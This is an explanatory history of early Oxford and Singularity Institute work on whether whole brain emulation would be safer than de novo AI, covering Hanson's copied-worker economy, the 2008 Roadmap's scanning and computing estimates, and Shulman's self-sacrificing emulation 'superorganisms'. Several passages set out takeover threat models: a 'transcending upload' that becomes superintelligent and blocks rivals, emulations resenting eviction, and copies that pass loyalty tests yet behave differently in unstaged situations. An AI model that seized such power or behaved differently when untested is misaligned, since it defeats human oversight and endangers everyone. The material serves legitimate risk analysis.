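# Early analyses of the safety of whole brain emulation by the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute, 2008–2013

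## Brain emulation and AI risk as they were understood by 2008

A whole brain emulation (emulation, or WBE) is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. The term also refers to the technology for making one. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Between 2008 and 2013, researchers at two small organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Singularity Institute in California, asked whether the arrival of machines that think as well as a person would be safer or more dangerous if engineers learned to copy people into computers first.

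### Copying a brain, borrowing from one, or doing without

Older writing calls an emulation an "upload". Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the method that many people expect to work first, which destroys the original brain. Technicians freeze the brain, go through it layer by layer, and record the neurons in each layer and how they connect. They then load the record into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave.

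Emulating a brain does not require a theory of thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared it to porting software. A programmer who knows the language of a program can move it to a new machine without understanding what the program does. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as synapses and cells. In Hanson's example, if each unit in a contract lawyer's brain is modelled well enough and the models are connected as the scan shows, the result should practise contract law the way the lawyer did.

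De novo AI is AI that people design or train without copying a brain. One example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions, which no human player does. The large language models of the 2020s are also de novo AI. Neuromorphic AI falls between de novo AI and emulation, because it borrows working principles from the brain without reproducing any particular person. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980, a program for recognising handwritten characters, had layers of artificial cells modelled on physiologists' findings about the visual cortex of cats. An emulation of the lawyer would have her memories and character, whereas the neocognitron had no one's, and most hopes that emulation would be a safer route rest on that difference.

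Definitions differ on whether an emulation must be conscious. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, requires only software that reliably mimics a brain's behaviour, and sets mental states aside. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counts an upload as successful only if it preserves the original's consciousness along with the memories, skills and values. The economic arguments work on either definition, but the moral arguments depend on which one is used.

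### The two institutes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study the long-term future of civilisation and the threats to it. Anders Sandberg, who had trained in computational neuroscience, and the mathematician Stuart Armstrong worked there.

The Singularity Institute was older than the Future of Humanity Institute and was not part of a university. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded it in 2000. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), by Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues, gives its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines improving machines. Salamon and Carl Shulman did research for the institute, and Luke Muehlhauser ran it from 2011. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research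 Institute (MIRI), the name on many reprints of its early papers.

Two contributors had their main jobs outside the two institutes. Robin Hanson was an economist at George Mason University in Virginia and also a research associate of the Oxford institute. Peter Eckersley was a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks on a blog about how suddenly AI would arrive, and Shulman wrote guest posts on emulation. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). These people belonged to a very small circle, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

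### Why AI looked dangerous

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* was the fullest statement of the worry about AI. Yudkowsky drafted it in 2006 as a chapter for a volume on global catastrophes, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. Yudkowsky reported finding no major works on the subject to cite. The chapter concerns what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work that humans can do.

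Some of the worry about AGI comes from its being software. Once one copy can do a job, its owner can run as many more as the available computers can hold. It may also think much faster than people do. At a million times human speed, a digital mind would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. Emulations would share both properties, so they could never be a purely reassuring alternative.

Self-improvement is the more contested part. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine clever enough to make itself cleverer would then find further improvements to make, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky's chapter compares this to the first nuclear reactor. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. If *k* is below one, a single improvement leads to 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in total, including itself, before the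 process dies out. At *k* = 0.9994, the total is about 1,670. At *k* = 1.0006, it has no limit. So researchers could advance AI slowly and steadily, as the physicists stacked their uranium and graphite, and still get a sudden jump when *k* passed one. The analogy doesn't give the value of *k* for any real AI, or a reason to think *k* stays constant as the easy improvements run out. Yudkowsky thought a sharp jump was likely but admitted that he could not calculate it.

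A fast, clever machine would be no threat if it wanted what people want, but the chapter argues that it might not, because many kinds of mind are possible. Humans all have nearly the same mental machinery, so they assume that anything intelligent shares much of it. Yet human minds make up a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and an AI could come from almost anywhere else in that range. Yudkowsky criticized optimists and pessimists equally for inferring what a superintelligence *would* do from what it *could* do. He called this mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after the example of a superintelligence that could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, which does not imply that it would. What an AI does depends on its goals, and its makers may get those wrong without any malice. In Bostrom's 2002 illustration, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem,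 and it converts the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for a powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity, and for the body of knowledge needed to build one. The chapter divides failed attempts to build such an AI into technical failures, in which the code does not do what its programmers believe it does, and philosophical failures, in which the code works as intended but the programmers had chosen the wrong goal.

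### Hanson's economy of copied workers

Hanson's 1994 essay starts from the assumption that AI is hard. In its scenario, computers reach the power of a human brain before anyone knows how to program them to think, and neuroscientists learn to model brain cells before they understand the brain as a whole. This was Hanson's impression after nine years in AI research, though he acknowledged in a footnote that many in the field disagreed. Human skill would then stay valuable, but people could manufacture it.

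Suppose the contract lawyer is an emulation who is indifferent to being copied, and an investor offers to pay for a copy. She will agree if the copy's life would be worth living, which mostly means that the copy can pay off the loan on its computer and still earn more than some minimum. As long as wages stay above that minimum, another copy is always worth making. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so wages fall to the lowest that any capable lawyer will accept. This happens even if most people would refuse the deal, because a few willing lawyers can each fill a large part of the profession with their copies.

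Years later, in Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson described where the wage *w* would settle. Put in symbols:

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *s*

Here *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one emulation, *T* is the cost of training an emulation for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies that share that cost, and *s* is the extra amount needed to get two good emulations to compete for the work. With many copies, *T*/*n* is close to zero. If *s* is also small, the wage falls to roughly the cost of the hardware, which with cheap computers is far less than a human needs to survive. The argument requires cheap copies of capable workers but depends little on where they came from, so Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* can make a similar case about AGI in general.

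Copying emulations would raise output as well as lower wages. A new emulation needs no childhood or schooling, so the workforce could grow as fast as factories can make computers. Shulman cites Hanson's models, in which the economy might double every few weeks or less, compared with about every twenty years for the present world economy.

Hanson concluded that people should welcome all this. Total wealth would rise, so anyone who owned shares, land or loans to emulations could stop working and keep getting richer, and governments could tax emulations to compensate those who lost. He argued that delay would make things worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held emulation back, and the first few people scanned could then immediately be run as huge numbers of fast copies. Later writers call computing power that accumulates before the software that can use it a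 "hardware overhang". An early start would make the change more gradual and its rewards less unequal. This argument for hurrying recurs in nearly everything the two institutes wrote on the subject.

Although everyone could gain, some people may not. People whose only asset is their ability to work lose almost everything, and Hanson admitted that political systems often fail to strike bargains of this kind. The plan also needs billions of fast, poor emulations to go on respecting the property of slow, rich humans. Hanson answered that short people don't rise up and kill tall people, because they live among them and can't be sure who would be next. He therefore wanted emulations to live, work and borrow alongside everyone else. His argument is fair for groups that think at the same speed and need each other's labour, but the emulations in this economy would soon have little use for human labour.

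### Bostrom's two warnings

Bostrom accepted most of this economics but reached a much darker conclusion. His 2002 paper introduced the field's term "existential risk", meaning a risk that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Among the risks it lists is a takeover by a "transcending upload", in a scenario where emulation arrives before human-level AI. An emulation is easier to enhance than a brain because its owner can run it faster, give it more hardware or improve its design. Past some point, the enhanced mind may be the one best able to find the next enhancement, so that Good's intelligence explosion starts from a human mind. If the process is quick, one former human becomes superintelligent while everybody else stays roughly where they were, and can then prevent anyone else from uploading. The future comes to reflect the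 preferences of that one person, who may be selfish or worse.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) described a slower disaster without a takeover. A population of emulations that copy themselves freely might double within days, faster than any economy could grow, and incomes would fall to subsistence. Emulations that spent time on anything unprofitable would then be at a competitive disadvantage. In one version, emulations begin to outsource mental functions such as arithmetic, and even their own decisions, to specialist firms. Those that outsource most do best, until the economy consists of intricate modules and no conscious beings remain. In the other version, the workers stay conscious but no longer have love, play, jokes or music, because the time is worth more as labour.

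Hanson's optimism depends mostly on well-enforced property rights, which Bostrom considered insufficient. The more productive minds might rob the rest. Even if they never did, they would be first to reach everything that nobody yet owns, which at that stage means most of the universe. A society could tax joyless work and subsidise the kinds of life it values, but then it would fall behind any rival that did neither. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton" could sustain such policies, meaning a single decision-making power at the top level of world order, with no serious rival. It could be a democratic world government as easily as a dictatorship.

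The paper argues only that nobody has good grounds for trusting competition to preserve what people care about, not that any of this will happen. That modest claim is hard to fault. Even Bayesian Investor's *Ems Evolve* (2017), a blog post written to calm the fear, finds little to disagree with in so cautious a paper. The two warnings fit together awkwardly, because the cure for runaway competition is a power without rivals, which is exactly what the transcending upload becomes.

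### Which should come first?

Bostrom's 2002 paper also argued that banning a lucrative technology rarely works, but that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which meant holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He therefore wanted superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, with one possible exception. If it mattered that superintelligence should come through uploading rather than through AI, then nanotechnology might be worth having early, since it would make uploading much easier. He left open whether it did matter.

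Yudkowsky had doubted for years that the choice would ever arise. In the mailing list post *Upgrading*, Yudkowsky (1999) answered the question of why anyone should worry about a human upload with "we aren't", because he expected that uploading a human would itself take a mind beyond the human level. In the 2008 chapter, he argued at more length that any society able to scan a brain and run it would already have far more computing power than AI needs, and would have spent years studying detailed pictures of neural circuits. Someone would probably have used that computing power and knowledge to build an AI by then. He compared setting out to upload and upgrade a human first to trying to get a jumbo jet by enlarging a bird.

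He was less one-sided about safety. A kind person starts out with all the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to put in deliberately. But designers can build an AI to stay stable while it changes itself, whereas the human brain did not evolve to be edited, and a mind pushed far beyond its natural range might go mad.

Those few pages were about all that anyone at either institute had published on the comparison. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom released a technical roadmap that treated emulation as an engineering project, possibly feasible by the middle of the century. If people might build it, and might have some say in when, then somebody had to work out whether it would be better for emulation to come before AI.

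## The 2008 Roadmap and what it said an emulation would require

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), soon known as the Roadmap, grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* page, the organisers invited experts in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology to discuss what would have to happen before emulation became feasible. The report combined a paper circulated before the workshop with the participants' contributions. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants, including Hanson, the nanotechnology theorists Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, and Kenneth Hayworth, who was developing a brain-slicing machine at Harvard.

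The workshop left out ethics, personal identity and the effects on society. Sandberg and Bostrom explained that such discussions would go better once people understood the brain better, and they expected future workshops to take them up. But the later arguments about risk depend on quantities that the Roadmap tried to estimate. The computing power an emulation needs determines how many copies its owner can run once the first one works, and how fast they think. The cost of scanning determines who can afford to make one. If a faithful copy would have to track every molecule, nobody is likely to make one this century, and the question of safety is not urgent.

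Sandberg and Bostrom also thought emulation was easier to forecast than AI, because it had a well-defined goal that seemed reachable by extending existing technology, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success. They adopted a standard from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who held that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would check them. On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson called the roadmap a major milestone on what he considered the most likely route to AI, though he was not a neutral judge, since he was a participant and the roadmap cites his work.

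### Emulation and simulation

In Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, a simulation reproduces what a system does, and an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of what it does. They put this formally in a footnote. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of a brain at time *t*. The state changes by a rule *f*, which depends on the inputs *I*, and produces outputs *O* by a rule *g*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

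A computer program has its own states and rules, *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if, when it starts in a matching state and receives the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same as the brain's rule *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory the diarist never recorded, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. The difference also matters for safety, because a program that merely imitates a kind person in familiar situations may do anything in an unfamiliar one.

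The formal definition, taken strictly, rules out emulating a brain. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until the copy and the original behave in unrelated ways. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the noise a brain already tolerates. An emulation that meets this standard will behave in a way the original might have.

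Like Hanson in 1994, Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that engineers can copy a brain from its parts and their local rules, without understanding it as a whole. For example, the brain may join the colour and shape of an object into one perception by making groups of neurons oscillate together. If so, a model with the right neurons and connections would produce the oscillations even if its makers didn't know about them. Sandberg and Bostrom still think somebody has to know which data matter, and enough about normal behaviour to tell whether the emulation is working.

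Sandberg and Bostrom divide success into stages. A project might first compile a parts list and a complete scan, then combine them into a database, then run a model that sleeps and wakes like a brain. Later it might produce the full range of human behaviour and learning without reproducing any particular person. The next stage is an emulation of one individual, with most of that person's memories and skills. Beyond this they list an emulation that can fill a person's job, one that is conscious, and one that is the same person as the original, but they don't examine those three.

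### How much detail is enough?

Emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning a size below which the details stop mattering. Computers have this property, so an emulator of an old games console can track the bits in memory and ignore the electric currents that carry them. In turbulent water, small eddies keep changing the large ones, so a model has to include everything. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation is infeasible if brains resemble turbulent water in this way.

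John Fiala, a participant, proposed a ladder of levels of detail, which the Roadmap adapted into eleven levels. Level 1 is ordinary AI programming, with no biology. Level 4 tracks every neuron and connection, with neurons that fire in pulses. Level 5 divides each neuron into compartments and tracks their voltages and ion channels, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave. Level 6 adds the concentrations of other chemicals. Levels 7 to 10 cover proteins and single molecules, and level 11 is quantum physics. Finer levels use simpler laws but require more computation.

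When the organisers informally polled the participants, the consensus seemed to be that emulation needs something between level 4 and level 6. Two people were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that the first emulations might need some elements from level 8 or 9, even if mature ones could run mostly at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what distinguishes one person's brain from another's, and that capturing everything that neurons compute probably required level 6 or finer. An informal poll of a dozen or so people who had accepted an invitation to a workshop on emulation is weak evidence, but most of the report's planning depends on it.

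### Scanning, modelling and computing

Sandberg and Bostrom also expected the first scans to be destructive. In their version, technicians cut a chemically preserved brain into slices about 50 nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are 50 nanometres across or less, so to follow them the pictures must show details of about 5 nanometres. That makes each data point a block of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, and the report gives 1.4 × 10²¹ of them for a human brain. (Elsewhere it gives 1.1 × 10²¹, which is what a brain of 1.4 litres works out to.)

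Microscopes already had that resolution in 2008, but they were far too slow. At a million data points per second, one microscope would take about 200 years to photograph ten cubic millimetres. In the report's scenario for a whole human brain, 1,000 slicing machines, each ten times as fast as the Harvard prototype, would work for three and a half years. Then 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each would photograph the slices in just under four years, if only a tenth of the tissue needed full resolution.

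Turning images into a working model is harder to plan. In 2008 people traced the outlines of cells mostly by hand, at one or two hours per cubic micrometre, and a human brain contains more than 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres. Software could plausibly take over the tracing, but an image of a synapse, the junction between two neurons, may not show how strongly it passes on a signal. Some synapses are "silent" until stimulation activates them, and they look just like active ones under the electron microscope. Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating such properties from images the hardest and least understood part of the task.

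The Roadmap estimated the processing power an emulation would need by multiplying the number of things to track by the operations per update and the updates per second. At level 5, 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ compartments each make 10¹⁵ compartments. Each compartment takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per update and needs 10,000 updates a second, so the total is 10²² operations per second. The Roadmap then extended past price trends to find the year in which $1 million would buy enough computing. Memory per dollar had been growing tenfold every 4.8 years. Processing per dollar had grown tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers but every 3.7 years for supercomputers, so the Roadmap gave two dates for processing.

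| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Year for memory | Operations per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Groups of neurons | 50 | by 2008 | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Single neurons that fire in pulses | 8,000 | 2019 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each compartment | 10,000 | 2019 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
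| 6 | Chemical concentrations | 10⁶ | 2029 | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10⁷ | 2034 | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 2038 | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Where in the cell the complexes are | 10⁹ | 2043 | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The processing figure printed for level 4 looks like a mistake. The inputs for that level multiply to 10¹⁹ operations per second, ten times the printed figure. Correcting it would make the level's processing dates about four to six years later.

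A project with $1 billion could expect enough memory about 14 years sooner than one with $1 million, and enough processing 19 years sooner on the ordinary trend or 11 on the supercomputer trend. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is enough, and that emulation of simple mammals should come one or two decades earlier. That conclusion depends heavily on which processing trend holds. On the supercomputer trend, $1 million would buy enough processing in 2033. On the ordinary trend, it wouldn't until 2068, and $1 billion wouldn't until 2049.

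The operation counts are uncertain as well. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich devised a model neuron that reproduced 21 known features of real neurons using 13 operations per simulated millisecond. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the biophysics, needed 1,200 operations to reproduce 19. If shortcuts like Izhikevich's preserve whatever matters, emulation needs perhaps a hundredth of the computing power. But nobody will know at first what they can safely leave out, so the earliest emulations may need more detail than later ones. If computing power is the limiting factor, they may also run slower than a living brain.

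### Uncertainties, and what the work might give to AI

Sandberg and Bostrom called the report a first draft. Besides the doubts about scale separation and about reading function from images, they listed biological complications that could make emulation harder or impossible, and gave each an informal likelihood. They thought emulations would very likely need undiscovered signalling chemicals and ion channels, but expected these to resemble the known ones and so cause little trouble. They thought emulations might also need to include glia, the brain's other main type of cell, which would raise the storage requirement at least tenfold. Quantum computation in the brain would be a profound obstacle, but they considered it very unlikely. They also noted that the world would get more warning if computing power matured last than if neuroscience did, a point that Eckersley and Sandberg later built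 on.

The Roadmap treats AI as both a possible product of emulation research and a rival to it. If researchers worked out how small circuits in the cortex learn, and could run those circuits efficiently as a general learning system, partial progress on emulation would help someone build neuromorphic AI. A real understanding of the mind would probably lead to AI too. Human-level AI would remove some of the reasons for wanting emulations, but it might also speed up neuroscience enough to make them possible anyway. The discussion takes up roughly a paragraph, gives no probabilities, and does not suggest that AI derived from emulation research might be dangerous. By 2011 that danger had become a main argument against hurrying the research.

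### The objection from noise

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that a digital computer can emulate an analogue brain because brains are too noisy for rounding errors to matter. They were answering an objection philosophers have often made, that voltages in a neuron vary smoothly while a computer has to round every number. If a computer stores a quantity in *M* bits, the signal exceeds the rounding error by about 20 log₁₀(2^*M*) decibels, or roughly 6 decibels per bit. Electrical recordings from brain tissue show fluctuations of millivolts over background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio of about a hundred to one. Seven bits are enough to exceed that ratio, and engineers can add more.

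Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, accepts most of the framework but thinks this answer dismisses the noise too quickly. Noise may be useful to a brain, and Shores cites work by A. F. Murray in which analogue noise helped artificial neural networks learn because small errors let them find better settings. The brain's noise may also be what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called "wild" randomness, in which extreme events occur far more often than a bell curve allows and each event affects later ones unpredictably. Shores doubts that a computer could reproduce such noise. If one did, the copy and the original would diverge, perhaps until they were different people.

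The claim that only analogue noise will do is weak. Murray's result suggests that noise helps learning, but it doesn't show that the noise has to vary continuously. Engineers routinely train neural networks using computer-generated random numbers, and the networks learn very well. A computer can also generate noise with rare, enormous jumps and long echoes, once someone has measured the pattern. If its random numbers aren't random enough, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest attaching a physical source of randomness.

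Two exact biological copies of one woman would drift apart just as emulations would, and her own life would diverge in the same way if she could live the same year twice. This drift is a problem for anyone who hopes to survive death as software. But for an emulation to be trustworthy, her character only needs to stay within its normal range, and most people's characters do so despite a lot of noise.

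Shores also discusses the neurologist Todd Feinberg's argument that the brain's layers all work together and none simply emerges from the one below. If so, Shores suggests, engineers would have to understand the higher layers before they could program the lower ones. This doesn't follow either, because a model that copies every layer and every connection between layers also copies the way they work together. The serious problem is that nobody can yet measure all the parts.

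### Brain maps and computers in 2025 and 2026

In 2008 the only complete wiring diagram of a nervous system was that of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had completely mapped the nervous systems of about ten such worms. FlyWire, a project in which scientists and volunteers corrected a computer's tracing of a female fruit fly's brain, published a map of 139,255 neurons in October 2024. A larger map, of a male fly, followed in September 2026. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives its size as 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. The map includes the nerve cord, so researchers can trace a circuit from the eyes to the legs.

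Seven electron microscopes ran for a year to photograph that fly, whose nervous system is the size of a poppy seed. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons. Scaling up by neuron count alone gives more than three million microscope-years, which doesn't account for human neurons being much bigger than a fly's.

Reconstructions of mammalian brains remain far behind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is ten times the volume of the largest block the Harvard machine had sliced by 2008, but only about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The largest human piece is about the same size, which is less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

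The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent fish larvae. In his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons writes that mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require a price of one cent per neuron. Most of the money spent mapping a mammalian brain goes to people who correct the computer's tracing, and Google's PATHFINDER software cuts that work about eightyfold. Other researchers now use a polymer to expand brain tissue up to twenty times its size, so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes and coloured labels can mark particular molecules. The labels may help with the step that Sandberg and Bostrom found hardest, because they show some of the chemistry that electron micrographs leave out.

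Recording from living brains has progressed more slowly. These recordings are the best way to check whether a model's neurons behave like real ones, but nobody has recorded even 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The record is about half for the worm and about 80 per cent for fish larvae, though the fish recordings are too slow to detect individual pulses. In mice, it is about a million neurons, or one per cent. Zanichelli and colleagues think that physical limits will prevent such recordings of whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. If so, researchers would have to learn from small animals how brain structure predicts activity and apply the rule to large ones, and no one has shown that this works.

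The computing forecast can be compared most directly with events. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest useful neurons needs about 10¹⁹ operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory, or about 20,000 graphics chips. That agrees well with level 4 in the table, especially with the slip corrected. At tens of thousands of dollars a chip, the hardware costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The supercomputer trend implied that $1 million would buy this hardware by 2019, which was far too optimistic. The ordinary trend implied that $1 billion would buy it by 2023, which was about right. Level 5 would take a thousand times as much processing.

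In 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of natural speed, mainly because of delays in passing messages between chips. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that moving data would become a limit. But the Fudan model is a simulation in their sense, rather than an emulation, because the group guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses.

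The fly provides a better test of the method. In 2024 researchers at Berkeley built a model from the real wiring of about 140,000 fly neurons, fed an artificial sugar signal into the taste neurons and let the activity spread. The model's responses matched recordings from living flies reasonably well for feeding and grooming. This supports the idea that a model built from wiring and simple local rules can produce behaviour without a theory of how the whole brain works, but the support is modest because the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model didn't learn or fly.

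Sandberg and Bostrom had expected computing power and funding for scanning to be the most likely constraints on emulation. Schons now puts the shortage of biological data first. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question. The participants voted on that question in 2007, and no experiment has settled it. Schons optimistically guesses that the first human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years, and cost tens of billions of dollars. That budget looks low, because he extrapolates in the same essay that the first human wiring map alone would cost about a hundred billion.

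He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to fill gaps in the data from each one. Such an emulation would think and learn like a human being but would not be a copy of any particular person, so its makers could not choose someone they already trusted and copy her.

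## Shulman's 2010 paper on copies that sacrifice themselves for the group

In Hanson's economy, many poor emulations can lose their jobs whenever a slightly better model appears. In a guest post of November 2008, which MinibearRex (2012) later summarised on the forum LessWrong, Shulman argued that emulations would resent "eviction" from their hardware, and could be quite dangerous if they were also smarter, faster and more united than humans. His 2010 paper is about emulations that would give up their hardware willingly.

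Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims, and compares the members to ants, bees and the cells of a body. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a seminar at Oxford in January of the same year, Shulman (2010) applied the argument to any software able to replace human workers.

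### Why deletion pays

People work badly when they are tired, bored or distracted, and they do no work asleep. Suppose the employer of Hanson's contract lawyer saves her state at intervals and finds out when she is at her best. For each contract, the employer starts a copy from that state, lets it do the job, and then deletes it to free the computer for another fresh copy. If the job needs background reading, one copy does the reading, and the employer saves its state and starts the working copies from there.

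Shulman thought that running only fresh copies might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. He didn't show a calculation, but plausible numbers give a similar result. If an ordinary emulation works eight hours a day at 70 per cent of its best, a computer that runs only fresh copies does 24/(8 × 0.7), or about 4.3, times as much work. If each task takes an hour, the computer uses up twenty-four copies a day.

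He expected training experiments to matter more, because their gains accumulate. An employer could teach thousands or millions of copies of the lawyer in different ways, test them all, make the best one the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Engineers could also alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most of these alterations would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. The programme would be too expensive unless the employer deleted the failures and reused their computers. Some discoveries would work only on the brain in which they were made, so a lineage that had been through many rounds would have advantages that its rivals couldn't adopt.

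### Keeping copies loyal, and finding people who agree

Similar methods can produce workers with known loyalties. An employer puts copies of one saved state through psychological tests and staged situations, and monitors their software directly. Every later copy starts from the same state, so the results apply to all of them. Copies drift apart as they have different experiences, so each copy in a superorganism consents to deletion after a limited time, before its values have changed much, and a fresh copy replaces it.

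A copy might behave differently in a situation that the testers didn't think to stage. Still, employers can't test a human worker this thoroughly and then hire a million identical copies of that person.

Most people would presumably refuse such a life. Shulman's first reason why some would accept it comes from the philosophy of personal identity. Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and that being the same individual is not important in itself. Someone who agrees may think that being deleted and replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies.

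The survey supports the argument only weakly, as Shulman partly acknowledged. The traveller has a successor who remembers everything up to the journey, but the deleted lawyer leaves behind only other copies, who share her past up to the snapshot and know nothing of her last hour.

His other reasons don't depend on any theory of identity. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Even a selfish person who is about to become two people, and cares equally about both, has a motive to make them loyal to each other. As with Hanson's lawyers, a few willing people would be enough.

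### Markets and national bans

At the subsistence wages Hanson predicted, emulations have nothing left after paying the rent on their hardware. If a new lineage gets 10 per cent more work out of each computer, it can pay up to 10 per cent more rent, and emulations who can't match that lose their computers. Shulman concluded that superorganisms of some kind could easily dominate an unregulated market.

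Superorganisms would also find it easier to pay for research. A firm that spends heavily on improving an emulated lawyer has to limit the number of copies, or her wage will fall to the cost of the hardware and the firm will never recover its money. Patents and copyright might help, but labour would make up so much of the cost of doing business that the temptation to piracy would be far greater than for any software today. Copies in a superorganism all want the group to prosper, so they can limit their own numbers without legal enforcement.

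A government could ban self-sacrificing copies. Shulman noted that it might need emulated police to enforce the ban, and that the police might have to be a superorganism to keep their values stable. Foreign competition is the larger problem. Suppose two economies of equal size both use emulations, but one bans self-sacrificing copies and doubles every five weeks, while the other allows them and doubles every four. After a year, the second is about six times as large as the first. The first country might repeal its ban to keep up, or its rival might grow strong enough to disarm it.

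Shulman had already described how one country might pull ahead in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), his contribution to the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate. Let *S* be the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, *H* the project's stock of hardware, and *E* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as knowledge accumulates. Then

d*S*/d*t* = *H* × *E*(*S*)

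If *E* grows in proportion to *S*, knowledge doubles at a steady rate, and a project with ten times the hardware doubles its knowledge ten times as fast. Shulman expected governments to seize any successful project they discovered, and a government could then give the project a large share of the nation's server farms. Nobody knows how *E* depends on *S*. If easy improvements run out early, a huge workforce discovers little more than a small one would, and the leader's advantage stays modest.

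### A war that kills nine-tenths of the attackers

Shulman gives the example of two countries with weapons of mass destruction, one inhabited by self-concerned individuals and the other by superorganisms. Whichever country strikes first destroys the other completely, but the victim's retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants.

A self-concerned citizen has a 90 per cent chance of dying if her side attacks. If she gives death a value of zero, she should favour attacking only if life after victory would be worth more than ten times her life in peace. Fear of being attacked gives her more reason to strike first, because she has no chance of surviving the other side's first strike. But if victory brings her nothing beyond survival, striking first makes sense only if she is more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming.

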